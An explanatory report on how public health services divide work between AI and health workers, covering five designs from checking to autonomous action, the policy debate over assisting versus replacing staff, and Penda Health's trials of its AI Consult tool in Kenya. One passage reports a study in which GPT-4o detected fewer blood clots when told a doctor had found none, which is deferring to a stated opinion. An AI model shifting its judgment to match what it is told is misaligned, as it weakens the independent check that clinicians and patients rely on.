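# AI in public health services: assisting health workers or replacing their tasks

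## Five ways to divide the work between AI and a health worker

Public health services in rich and poor countries have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that health staff used to do without it, including recognising an illness from its symptoms, reading an X-ray, choosing a drug and deciding which patients need to come in. Some of the software does one narrow task, such as looking for signs of tuberculosis on a chest X-ray. Some runs on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that write answers in ordinary language. When software of either kind advises a health worker on diagnosis or treatment during care, doctors call it clinical decision support.

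People usually debate whether these AI tools will be co-pilots or replacements. In a co-pilot design, a health worker decides every case and the AI checks or drafts. In a replacement design, the AI decides at least some cases that a health worker used to decide. These are the ends of a range of arrangements, which differ in when a person looks at the case and what that person can still change. Following one patient through them shows the differences.

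### One child, five designs

A mother brings her three-year-old daughter to a public clinic in Kenya after two days of cough and fever. The clinician on duty is a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and sees patients without a doctor present. The girl's malaria test is negative and she breathes 44 times a minute. World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines treat 40 or more breaths a minute as a sign of pneumonia in a coughing child her age, so she needs an antibiotic and a return visit. With sixty patients waiting, the clinical officer could easily overlook the breathing rate, diagnose a cold and send her home with paracetamol.

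In the checking design, the worker makes a plan first and the AI comments on it. The clinical officer examines the girl and types her findings and plan into the clinic's electronic record, and the whole note goes to the software. If the plan treats a cold but the note records 44 breaths a minute, a warning appears before the girl leaves. The officer can change the plan, ask the mother another question or ignore the warning. If nobody counted the breaths, the software can't check the plan against a breathing rate and can at most prompt the officer to count them.

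Drafting reverses the order. The AI proposes an answer or plan, and a worker approves or changes it before it takes effect. The software receives the girl's history and measurements, perhaps from a recording of the conversation, but no plan. It returns a diagnosis of pneumonia and a prescription for amoxicillin for the officer to approve, edit or delete. The survey *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) calls this draft-and-queue work and requires an independent review by a clinician before anything happens. Independent review is difficult because the officer starts from the AI's answer and may never form her own. Checking and drafting both keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each AI output before it takes effect.

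Under sorting, the AI decides which cases a worker sees, or how many workers see each case. The mother answers questions on a phone, or a receptionist enters the girl's temperature and breathing rate, and the software assigns the girl to a group before any clinician has met her. With a breathing rate of 44, she should go to the front of the queue. Without that figure, she may look like the many children with colds whom the software sends home with advice, and nobody at the clinic will examine her. The clinical officer has full control over the children who reach her but none over the others unless their mothers bring them back. A milder version changes only the order of the queue, so every child still sees someone, though some wait longer. In X-ray reading, the software can also assign one radiologist to images it rates as low-risk and two to the rest.

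Under acting with later review, the AI's decision takes effect at once, and health workers check all or a sample of the cases afterwards. An assistant counts the girl's breaths and does the malaria test, the software issues the prescription, and the mother leaves with the amoxicillin. A doctor reviews the cases that evening or at the end of the week. If the child only had a cold, the clinic can phone the mother and stop the course. If a child with pneumonia went home untreated, the call may come too late. The protection depends on how soon the review happens and what share of cases it covers, and a ministry can set both. A doctor who reads one case in twenty will find repeated errors but will probably never see this girl's file.

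When the software acts alone, its decision takes effect without a worker reviewing the case. The inputs and the prescription can be the same as when a worker reviews the case later. People still monitor overall results, such as how many children come back sicker, and can change a threshold or switch the system off. Those changes help later patients, but the current child's remaining safeguard is her mother noticing that she is getting worse.

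The software doesn't determine which of these designs a clinic gets. The same LLM that turns the girl's findings into "probable pneumonia, amoxicillin" can send that line to a warning box, to an approval queue, to the reception desk or straight to the pharmacy. Habit can also change how the work is divided. A clinical officer who approves two hundred drafts a day formally decides every case but may stop checking the drafts. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a paper on autonomous prescribing, draws on surveys to predict that such systems will seldom run without at least nominal sign-off by a clinician. If the sign-off is only nominal, the system is formally a co-pilot, but in practice the AI makes the decision.

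The role given to an AI model affects what it produces. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 100 written radiology reports, half of them from patients with a blood clot in the lung, and varied the role it was given in the instructions. Accuracy ranged from 87% to 95% depending on the role. When asked for a second opinion, the model recognised 45 of the 50 real clots if told that a doctor had found one, and 40 if told that the doctor had found none. No doctor took part, and newer models may give less weight to a stated opinion, but the result is a reason to doubt that tests of software in one role will hold in another.

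Other classifications draw the lines between levels in different places, so the word "autonomous" can mislead. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes American doctors use for billing, and its *CPT Appendix S* sorts AI services into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. The version of AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* that preceded a May 2026 revision split the autonomous class into three levels. At the lowest level, the software offers a diagnosis or treatment options, and a clinician must act to carry them out. At the middle level, the software starts to act but gives an alert and a chance to override it. At the highest level, the software starts the treatment, and a clinician who disagrees must take the initiative to contest it. A drafting tool could therefore count as autonomous for American billing even if a person approves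 every prescription.

Radiologists have a scheme closer to the one used here. The Radiological Society of North America has publicised a framework by Rajpurkar and Eric Topol with three models. In the AI-first model, the software prepares the material and the radiologist interprets it. In the doctor-first model, the radiologist begins and the AI adds a report and suggestions for follow-up. The third, case allocation, is a form of sorting. Rajpurkar argues that radiologists are now afraid to trust AI but rely on it too much to ignore it, and that clear roles would solve this problem.

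Researchers have tested some parts of the range far more than others. In *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, Rokach (2026) used LLMs to classify 8,532 AI studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register, and found only 184 of systems that can change a treatment without a person reviewing each decision. Of those, 68% concern the automatic control of blood glucose. The trial Rokach describes that is closest to the case of a child with a cough gives clinics an AI stethoscope for children with upper respiratory infections, and aims to cut unnecessary antibiotics. Africa, South America and South Asia together account for under 5% of the studies with a known location, although the count excludes trials that appear only in other registers.

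### The workers, and who chooses the design

The clinical officer in the example does much of a doctor's work after shorter training. In other clinics a nurse holds the same post, or a nurse takes the measurements and a doctor decides. Community health workers are briefly trained local people who visit households, give basic care and refer patients; in India they are called ASHAs. Radiologists are doctors who specialise in reading scans. Kenya has 240 radiologists for more than 56 million people, about one for every 230,000, and needs more than 5,000, according to *The Risk of Standing Still* (Agarwal, Assamoi and colleagues, 2026). The paper, from the Tony Blair Institute, urges governments to adopt AI faster.

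The supply of health workers for AI to assist varies widely between countries. WHO's latest projection, from September 2026, is a worldwide shortage of 11.1 million health workers by 2030, with 67 countries unable to staff their services adequately. The shortage persists even though the workforce grew from 44.8 workers per 10,000 people in 2006 to 67.9 in 2025, as Anews' *Nearly 1 in 4 doctors worldwide approaching retirement age* (2026) reports. Europe has 13 times as many doctors per head as Africa and six times as many nurses and midwives. In 2022 WHO projected a shortage of 10 million, and its *Key publications* page attributes the increase to slower progress and diverging trends between and within regions. ICT&health's *Global health workforce still 34 million workers short* (2026) covers a study that used a stricter standard and found a shortage of more than 34 million doctors, nurses,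 midwives, dentists and pharmacists, based on the number needed for moderate levels of universal health coverage.

Clinics can be short of workers even where trained people are unemployed. Africa has about 46% of the health workers it needs, but an estimated one million trained health professionals there have no job, many of them recent graduates, according to WHO Africa's *African countries commit to train and retain 3 million more health workers*. Closing the gap would cost an extra US$4 to US$6 per person per year. In some places, then, the jobs that AI would take over are vacant because they are unfunded, and a ministry could fund them and hire people instead.

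Health workers seldom choose how to divide their work with AI. Health ministries buy the software and write the rules for its use, together with the regional governments that run clinics in many countries, such as Kenya's counties and India's states. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration decide whether a product may be sold and for what purpose. WHO issues guidance but cannot impose a design. Those who pay for care also influence the choice, because a clinic is unlikely to run a service it cannot bill for.

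### Replacing a task and replacing a job

Each design changes only some of a health worker's tasks. With the feverish girl, the clinical officer takes a history, counts breaths, pricks a finger for the malaria test, makes a diagnosis, writes a prescription and explains the doses to the mother. She may also notice that the child is thin for her age. Software acting alone would take over the diagnosis and the prescription, but someone would still have to do the rest. That could be the same clinical officer, now with time for more patients, or a lower-paid assistant who replaces her. The design determines which tasks the software takes over, but the number of posts depends on budgets and on how many patients are waiting.

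A hospital that gives its chest X-rays to an AI program replaces one of its radiologists' tasks, but radiologists still have to read the other scans. Few AI products exist for vascular, head and neck, spine or thyroid imaging, partly because developers need many annotated examples and so favour common scans, according to *AI isn't replacing radiologists* in Works in Progress. Ultrasound is even harder for AI because the operator takes images from many angles, without the standard planes used in X-rays.

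Governments have also moved tasks between people before. Health planners gave community health workers priority in the 1970s, and their number has since grown to more than 6 million. Agarwal and colleagues cite them as a case in which authorities took managed risks to reach people whom doctors did not reach. The comparison with AI is limited because a community health worker can see that a child is limp and refuse to leave her there, whereas software depends on what someone enters.

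### Measuring accuracy and measuring care

Sensitivity is the share of ill people that a test or program flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Suppose 100 children with a cough and fever come to the clinic and 10 of them have pneumonia. If the software flags 9 of those 10, its sensitivity is 90%. If it clears 72 of the other 90, its specificity is 80%. It has flagged 27 children, of whom 18 do not have pneumonia. If a clinical officer checks the software's results, those 18 false alarms take a little of the officer's time. If the software acts alone, those 18 children get antibiotics they don't need, and the one child it missed goes home untreated.

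The ratio gets worse as the illness gets rarer. Among 1,000 children of whom only 10 have pneumonia, the same software would still flag 9 of the 10, along with 198 children without pneumonia. *Misaligned by design*, which looks at generative AI in Nordic and European primary care, describes low prevalence as a defining feature of that setting and reports that it is missing from existing evaluations. In the radiology experiment by Chappidi and colleagues, for example, half of the 100 patients had a clot, compared with about 5% in the pool of reports from which they drew the sample. They had good reason to include enough ill patients to measure sensitivity, but the mix is far from that of an ordinary working day.

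An accurate program can still leave patients no better off, so trials and public programmes measure the care as well. Process measures record whether the worker did the right thing, such as counting breaths, testing for malaria or giving the correct drug. Reviewers can take them from the records within days, but they only stand in for the outcome families care about, which is whether the child recovered. Outcomes are harder to study because most feverish children get better whatever care they receive. If one in a hundred becomes seriously ill, a trial of 193 children, the median enrolment among the studies Rokach counted, would have about two such cases across all its groups, too few to compare designs.

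Access concerns whether the girl gets care at all, how long she waits and how much it costs. *Re-thinking performance assessment for primary care*, by a European expert panel, suggests indicators such as the average number of days patients wait to see a general practitioner and how much they pay. Checking can do little for access because it needs a clinician in the room, but software that acts alone could help a great deal, for example at night or in a village without a clinic.

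Continuity of care means that the same people, or at least the same clinic with the same record, look after a patient over time. A third fever in two months may point to a problem that no single visit would reveal. *Governing the attention dividend* describes primary care as depending on recognizing such patterns, and cites a nationwide cohort study in which even continuity with a clinic, rather than with one clinician, was associated with fewer adverse outcomes. Patient satisfaction is measured through surveys, with questions such as whether the mother felt listened to and would come back. Satisfaction is worth having, but it doesn't show that the treatment was appropriate, since a mother may be just as satisfied when her child is given an unnecessary antibiotic.

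Zeng, Tudor Car and colleagues (2026) proposed standards built on such measures in *PRIMARY-AI*, a four-page article published in *Nature Medicine* in February. They argue that rapid deployment without proper standards could undermine the core functions of primary care, and they would judge an AI tool by its effect on four of them: continuity, coordination between services, comprehensiveness (one place that deals with most problems) and person-centred care. "Outcomes-based", in their sense, therefore covers much more than recovery from one illness. A sorting tool could correctly send the girl home three times and still do badly by their standard if nobody connects the three fevers.

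The review *Artificial intelligence in primary care* uses a longer list that also includes safety, equity and health workers' own experience. Either approach would need evidence on continuity, but almost none exists. According to *Misaligned by design*, no current benchmark measures how AI performs over repeated visits by the same patient.

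## The argument for assisting health workers and the argument for replacing tasks

Health officials in several countries have said that AI will not replace health workers. Anupriya Patel, India's minister of state for health, called fears of replacement "largely misplaced" at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 17 February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI will reduce burden of doctors, not replace them* (2026). Four days later, Singapore's health minister, Ong Ye Kung, told reporters that doctors and nurses must stay in the loop, as The Straits Times reported in *MOH to share AI experience in healthcare with National AI Council* (2026). In February 2024, Job Nyameino, head of informatics at Kenya's health ministry, told a panel in Nairobi that AI would never replace medics, according to The Star's *Ministry of Health embraces AI in health services* (2024).

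The case for assisting health workers rests on at least six separate claims. They don't all apply to the same tasks, and a ministry could accept some and reject others.

### Six claims for keeping a health worker in charge

A health worker notices things that never reach the record. The clinical officer who examines the feverish three-year-old may hear that the mother is coughing too, which raises the possibility of tuberculosis at home. If she doesn't type that in, the software doesn't have it. But the record is growing. The Press Information Bureau's *Transforming Healthcare Delivery Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an overview of Indian projects by the government's press office, lists a stethoscope that sends heart and lung sounds to AI software and an app that estimates breathing rate from a video of the face. The health worker's advantage is also weak for work done at a distance.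 A radiologist in another city who reads the girl's chest X-ray sees the same image as the software and has never met her.

The second claim is that people and machines make different errors, so each can catch the other's. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. Then a yellow box on her screen prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened to his chest with her stethoscope, which the software had no way to do, and heard a whoosh. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would have missed it on any other day.

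A single case in which software catches a health worker's mistake doesn't show that the two do better together than either would alone. Suppose a clinical officer misses 20 of every 100 children with pneumonia and the software misses 10. If their errors are unrelated, the software flags 18 of the officer's 20 misses. If she accepts all 18 warnings, only two children go untreated. If she accepts half of them, 11 go untreated, one more than if the software had decided alone. The software would flag fewer of her misses if their errors overlap, as they may when nobody has counted the child's breaths.

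Someone must also answer for the decision. ETV Bharat's *AI Designed To Augment And Support Not Replace Clinicians* (2026) reports that Patel told the summit AI can never be responsible for its decisions and that humans must be. A clinician who signs each prescription gives the family a person to question. But people can answer for a system without reviewing every case. Hospital laboratories answer for their machines' results even though nobody repeats the individual tests. A clinical officer who has ten seconds for each draft can be blamed for a mistake, but she can't give the child a real second opinion.

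Patients trust people and confide in them. A mother may admit to a nurse she has known for years that she stopped the last course of antibiotics early to save some for another child, but never mention it to an AI app. In the foreword to the Centre for Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Health* (2026), a report from Singapore, Ong put trust at the core of healthcare and warned that treating AI as a substitute for human judgement could undermine care. Yet patients don't confide in every clinician. A teenager who wants contraception may prefer an app to a clinic where her aunt works, and many patients already take medical questions to consumer AI tools. Using AI to assist health workers can also reduce trust. The Star reported that Kenyan patients commonly distrust diagnoses from doctors who rely solely on internet searches, and some may feel the same about a doctor who reads out an AI's draft.

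The fifth claim is that workers keep their skills and gain new ones. Njeri said the tool that flagged the infant's heart rate helps clinicians remember protocols and new guidelines. How much skill workers keep probably depends on the tool's design. An officer still has to form her own plan if the software only checks it, but if the software drafts the plan, she may lose the skill for lack of practice, which is called deskilling. A ministry might accept that loss for a task the software does reliably, but it would then need a plan for days when the power or the connection fails.

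Lastly, staff have to accept a tool before they will use it. The Standard's *How AI could help fix Kenya's overstretched healthcare system* reports that some clinicians in Kenya fear for their jobs and others worry that algorithms will undermine their judgement. At the 2024 panel, Sarah Kiptinness, head of clinical services at the private clinic chain Penda Health, advised presenting AI as a complement to health workers to improve their attitudes towards it. That is a reason to call a tool an assistant whether or not it replaces tasks. Staff approval doesn't show that patients do better, and staff have an interest in keeping their jobs. They would also gladly give up some tasks. Ong said in September 2026 that Singapore's health workers hope AI can take over note-taking and roster planning, according to CNA's *AI replacing certain tasks, but not entire jobs*.

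### Where there is no worker to assist

Most of these claims depend on a qualified worker being present. Neither checking nor drafting can work at a health post without a clinician. In May 2026, Agarwal and colleagues at the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's think tank, argued that the relevant comparison for new technology is often no care at all, or a community health worker with minimal diagnostic support. They cite 8 million deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries from conditions that timely, high-quality care could treat.

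Whether the same software is worth using can depend on what it is compared with. The program in the earlier example flags 9 of 10 children with pneumonia and wrongly flags 18 of the 90 without it. In a village with no clinic, but with someone who can hand out the drugs, it would get antibiotics to nine sick children who would otherwise have had none, and it would also lead to 18 unnecessary courses. If it made the decisions at a clinic where the officer already finds nine of the ten and wrongly treats only five, it would add 13 unnecessary courses and find no more of the children with pneumonia.

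However, "no care at all" seldom fully describes what happens without the software. The mother may buy medicine from a shop, wait for a community health worker's next visit or walk four hours to a hospital. If the software misdiagnoses the girl with a cold and the mother cancels the walk, the girl is worse off than she would be without the software. The 8 million deaths also include people who reached a clinic and got poor care there, and for them the fair comparison is with a better clinic. A ministry has to consider what else it could do with the money. In parts of Africa, it could hire trained health workers who have no job.

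Agarwal and colleagues say that greater need does not justify different standards of safety or effectiveness. They also want regulators to judge each tool against the care people actually get, but these two positions are harder to combine than they suggest. Software that misses three of ten pneumonias is better than a health post with no staff but worse than a good clinic, so a regulator who compares it with existing care could approve it for a village and reject it for the capital. Supporters can say that both places face the same standard, which is improvement on the care they already have, but the villagers would still get software that the capital had rejected.

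Reviewing AI output also uses scarce staff time. Outpatient departments in India's government hospitals can see 15,000 people a day, according to *AI to Ease Healthcare Burden, Not Replace Doctors* (2026), a report of a speech by the health secretary, Punya Salila Srivastava. One minute of review per patient would take 250 staff hours a day. If checking a draft properly takes a doctor as long as making the decision herself, the draft saves no time, and if she checks it faster, she will probably catch fewer errors.

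It is also uncertain whether review makes decisions more accurate. When software is right more often than the reviewer, many of the reviewer's changes will turn correct answers into wrong ones. The reviewer helps only by spotting the software's errors, which is a different skill from diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues point to parts of imaging, dermatology and pathology where well-validated systems already match or exceed clinicians. That supports replacement for those tasks, but it is much weaker evidence for replacement in consultations where much of the information comes from asking the right question.

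The last part of the case concerns delay. Agarwal and colleagues describe two ways regulators misjudge risk. First, regulators consider the harm a new tool might do but not the harm of waiting. Voters reinforce this by blaming governments more readily for visible harm from something new than for deaths that would have happened anyway. Second, regulators apply similar scrutiny to very different tools, so appointment software waits in the same queue as a system that diagnoses without a clinician. Agarwal and colleagues disagree with the usual advice to begin with low-risk tools and move slowly to riskier ones, because many of the tools that could help most also carry more risk.

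The argument that delay harms patients assumes that the tool works. If it doesn't improve care, waiting does patients no harm, and a ministry can find out through a trial. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, argued for patience after OpenAI and Penda Health announced favourable results from Kenyan clinics. His article, *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (Okumu, 2026), says that AI could be the bridge that primary care there has lacked, but that the most dangerous moment in a revolution is a premature celebration. The two sides disagree more about how much evidence justifies starting than about AI itself, and the answer should depend on whether a ministry can reverse the decision. A ministry can withdraw an on-screen warning box in a day, but it would find it much harder to reopen a health post that closed because software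 was supposed to do its work.

### Machine care for the poor

The main moral objection to replacement is that poor patients may end up with software while richer ones see clinicians. This could happen without anyone planning it. A ministry might install software in remote health posts as a stopgap, complaints about the missing clinicians might die down, and the finance ministry might then stop funding the vacant posts. Patients in the capital would keep their doctors, who would also have AI to check their work. Patel told the summit that AI cannot compete with clinicians and can only compensate for their absence. Clinicians are absent mostly from poor and rural places, so patients there would be the most likely to get software instead.

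Supporters can reply that there are already two tiers, one with care and one without, and that refusing the software would not bring a doctor to the village. This is a good reply in the first year, but by the tenth its strength depends on whether the ministry has kept hiring. Outlook India's *AI Must Serve Equity, Not Exclusivity* (2026) reported Patel's view that India should judge technology in healthcare by its capacity to reduce inequities. A ministry applying this test would publish, for each district, the share of patients who see a clinician and the number of posts it funds, both before and after the software is introduced.

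Which patients get software also matters less if they are chosen on medical grounds. Yogan Pillay and Neli Mokhunoane of the Gates Foundation, writing about South Africa in Daily Maverick's *Primary healthcare of the future*, propose "digital self-care", which includes HIV self-tests, blood-pressure monitoring at home and chatbots for refills and side effects. Clinics could then concentrate on people with acute, complex or unstable conditions, while stable patients would use the phone whether they lived in a rich suburb or a township. Pillay and Mokhunoane describe AI as a force multiplier and not a replacement for people, although their plan would move some routine contacts from nurses to software. For some tasks, patients who get only a doctor could even have the worse service, for example if software reads scans better than the average doctor does.

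### What "not replace" covers

Officials' promises about replacement are consistent with the systems their ministries use only if "replace" is read narrowly. On the day Patel dismissed fears of replacement, she also said that AI would carry out "routine high volume tasks" and leave doctors the complex cases. Four days earlier, the Press Information Bureau had listed AI systems the government was using, including two that sort patients. One reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis in eight states and territories, free of charge to the government, "to bypass specialist shortages". The other is used in a programme for diabetic eye disease that had reached 7,100 patients at 38 facilities. Staff without specialist training photograph the retina, and software grades the image to decide who needs an urgent referral.

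Other Indian systems do match the promise. The national telemedicine service, eSanjeevani, uses AI to suggest diagnoses to health workers, and the Press Information Bureau credits these suggestions with helping in 12 million of 282 million consultations between April 2023 and November 2025. A tool for brain scans, in use at more than 30 facilities, requires a radiologist to sign every report, according to the bureau's *Trust, Diversity and Inclusion* (2026). The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *India Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) calls for oversight in proportion to risk, which leaves room for lighter review of products where the ministry thinks an error would do little harm.

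Kenya also combines the two approaches. The ministry plans to give decision support to its network of more than 100,000 community health promoters, according to iAfrica's *Kenya to Deploy AI in Community Health System to Support Frontline Workers*. Under this plan, workers can still decide each case. The ministry has also rolled out 80 portable X-ray units with AI software for distribution across 43 counties. KDRTV's *Kenya Showcases AI-Powered Chest X-Ray Tool for Detecting TB at UNGA81* explains that the software picks out people who need a laboratory test for tuberculosis, so nobody has to wait for a specialist to review every image. The laboratory test protects people from unnecessary treatment, but it doesn't help someone with tuberculosis whose X-ray the software classifies as normal.

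What Singapore buys matches what it says more closely. The radiology tools in its primary care serve as what the Centre for Healthcare Innovation calls a "second set of eyes", and clinicians keep responsibility. Singapore also has more clinicians to assist, which may explain the match better than principle does. Ong said in September that AI usually takes over some of a worker's tasks and, for now, leaves the job itself in place, which is more exact than a promise not to replace anyone.

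When officials in India and Kenya say AI will "not replace" health workers, they are mostly talking about posts. Software that reads X-rays takes nobody's job in places where no radiologist ever read them, but it still makes decisions that a radiologist would make in a better-staffed hospital. Patients cannot tell from the officials' promise who checks those decisions.

### The economists' version

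Economists have a similar argument about work in general. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) distinguishes automation, in which AI copies what people do, from augmentation, in which it lets them do new things. He argues that technologists, executives and policymakers have too much incentive to automate. One of his concerns is that workers are in a weaker position when AI merely imitates them than when it extends their abilities, because in the second case they can still insist on a share of the value they create (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2022).

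David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that AI could let people with less training do work that now needs an elite expert. His example is nurse practitioners, American nurses who took on tasks once reserved for doctors. Kenya's clinical officers have a similar role. Daron Acemoglu, also an economist at MIT, and Pascual Restrepo describe automation as pushing workers out of some tasks while new tasks bring them back. They warn about machines that are just good enough to replace people but barely raise productivity. In a clinic, the equivalent would be software that makes the easy diagnoses and sends every difficult patient to a hospital that has no more staff than before.

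In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) dispute the assumption that automating tasks must harm jobs and equality. They argue that when a machine takes over the part of a job that needed a rare skill, more people can do the rest. India's eye programme fits this argument. The software does the eye specialist's grading, so a worker who could not grade a retina can now run the screening. The same software replaces a task for the specialist and assists the other worker.

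The economic argument needs some adjustment for a public service. A company that automates a task can cut staff to raise its profit, but a health ministry often has more patients than its staff can treat and more approved posts than it can fill, so automation may not eliminate jobs at first. The bargaining power that Brynjolfsson describes still matters later, when health workers ask the government to fund those posts and the government can reply that the software is handling the work.

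### Which claims evidence can test

Most of the claims are factual and can be tested. To find out how much a health worker notices beyond the record, researchers could give the software only the clinical officer's note, have a second clinician examine the same children, and count how often something missing from the note changed the treatment. To find out whether clinicians and software make different errors, they need three results for the same patients: the clinician's unaided decision, the software's decision, and the clinician's decision after seeing the software's advice. A study that reports only the last of these can't show whether the software would have done better alone. To find out how the tool affects clinicians' skills, researchers could switch it off after six months and compare its users with colleagues who never had it.

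The argument for replacing tasks also rests on factual claims. Timing health workers can show how long they take to review the software's output. Household surveys can show what families do when the nearest clinic has no clinician, and whether the software's reassurance keeps some of them from travelling to see one. Whether delaying the tool's use leads to more deaths depends on how much it improves care, which trials can measure. The two-tier objection includes a prediction that governments will stop funding posts once software does the work, which can be checked against their budgets.

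Two questions would remain after all these studies. One is whether a patient is owed a person who is accountable for the individual decision, even if software makes fewer mistakes. The other is whether a government may offer a village software it would not accept for the capital, on the grounds that the village has nothing now. Evidence can show how much missed illness and needless treatment each choice leads to, but a ministry still has to decide whether the benefits justify that harm.

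## AI that checks the clinician's plan: trials in Kenya and Nigeria

Much of the evidence on AI that checks a clinician's plan comes from Penda Health, the private clinic chain in Nairobi where a yellow box prompted Vyonne Njeri to listen to a baby's heart. Penda runs 16 clinics, most of them in low- and middle-income neighbourhoods, and its clinical officers see more than 1,000 patients a day. Its software, AI Consult, reads what an officer types and comments on it. Clinicians' notes improved in two studies of the software, but neither study could show that patients did better. In a Nigerian study, a doctor in the clinic examined the same patients, and the results help explain the gap between better notes and patient outcomes.

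### How AI Consult works

Penda first tried simpler software. Around 2020 it built decision trees into its electronic record, with reminders for some common conditions, and within a year its clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose from the national level of about 40% to over 90%. But the trees covered only those conditions. In February 2024 Penda added an LLM that gave feedback when an officer clicked a button, but officers used it in only about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda then rebuilt the tool so that officers no longer have to request feedback.

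Suppose the girl with the cough and fever comes to a Penda clinic. The clinical officer fills in separate fields of the electronic record for the main complaint, her clinical notes, the tests she wants, the diagnosis and the drugs. Each time she moves to the next field, the record system sends the LLM everything she has entered so far, without the girl's name or other identifying details. It also sends fixed instructions that describe the clinic, summarise Kenyan guidelines and give examples of serious and minor problems. The LLM returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

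A green tick means the software found no problem. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that she must read and acknowledge before going on. Penda set the tool to show a red alert when vital signs are missing, so she would get one if nobody had taken the girl's. After acknowledging it, she can still leave her plan as it is. If she changes something, the software runs again and the alert may turn yellow or green. The software can't order a test, alter a prescription or keep the girl in the clinic, and the girl's mother never sees its results.

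Penda's staff had to decide when the software should give feedback and how often. They first considered running it when the officer sent a patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had usually explained the next steps, and changing them in front of the patient was awkward. An early version showed no green tick, so officers waited in case an alert was coming. Another raised red alerts for so many missing details of the patient's history that complying would have changed the officers' way of working too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold. A clinic that connected the same LLM to its records without this work could get quite different results.

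### Fewer errors in the notes

AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, and most of the researchers work at Penda or OpenAI. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covers about 40,000 visits handled by 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. The software also ran in the background for the second group without showing them alerts, so the researchers could see which alerts it would have raised.

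They then drew a random sample of 5,666 visits and asked 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, to score the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment for each visit from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The doctors didn't know that the study was about AI. From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors, 32% fewer errors in taking the history and 10% fewer in choosing tests than colleagues without it.

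These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, the tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. The figures imply that reviewers found a treatment error in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and still in 49% with it.

Two doctors scored 1,387 of the visits and often disagreed. On whether the treatment contained an error, they agreed only modestly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement tends to hide a difference between groups, so it doesn't undermine the result. A preference for fuller notes shared by the reviewers could undermine it, because officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, with a median of about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study. They also spent longer on each visit, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0, and the extra time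 came mostly from visits where the software had commented many times.

When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This small difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the call. Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of the quality of care. Patients given inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because they had got the medicine they wanted.

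Penda's own safety reports include one death in each group. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate died after a visit in which the software, running silently, had raised several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the software had recommended oxygen. The infant's clinician did have the tool, but alerts did not appear reliably on the screen in those first weeks, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the software's advice had caused harm.

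Getting officers to act on the software's alerts also took a good deal of human effort. In the first month, officers with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as officers who never saw them. Treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached officers individually and showed them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20%. The 13% reduction in treatment errors therefore reflects both the software and this campaign, and a ministry that bought only the software should expect a smaller reduction.

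### The randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, a team that included three of its authors began a trial in the same network, with patients' health as its main measure. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and 9,691 patients who visited between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. Two of the paper's authors work at Penda and hold stock options in it.

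The researchers randomised officers rather than patients because an officer would remember the software's advice on one patient when treating the next. They gave 52 officers AI Consult and switched it off for the other 51. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to a hospital or emergency department, and harm such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants who didn't know which group a patient was in phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two family doctors from a panel of six then independently judged each reported event, also without knowing the group.

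Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, this means about 23% fewer failures with the AI. The interval runs from 45% fewer to 8% more, so the trial did not establish that the tool prevents treatment failures. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted ratio, and in the simple count the AI group had slightly more failures.

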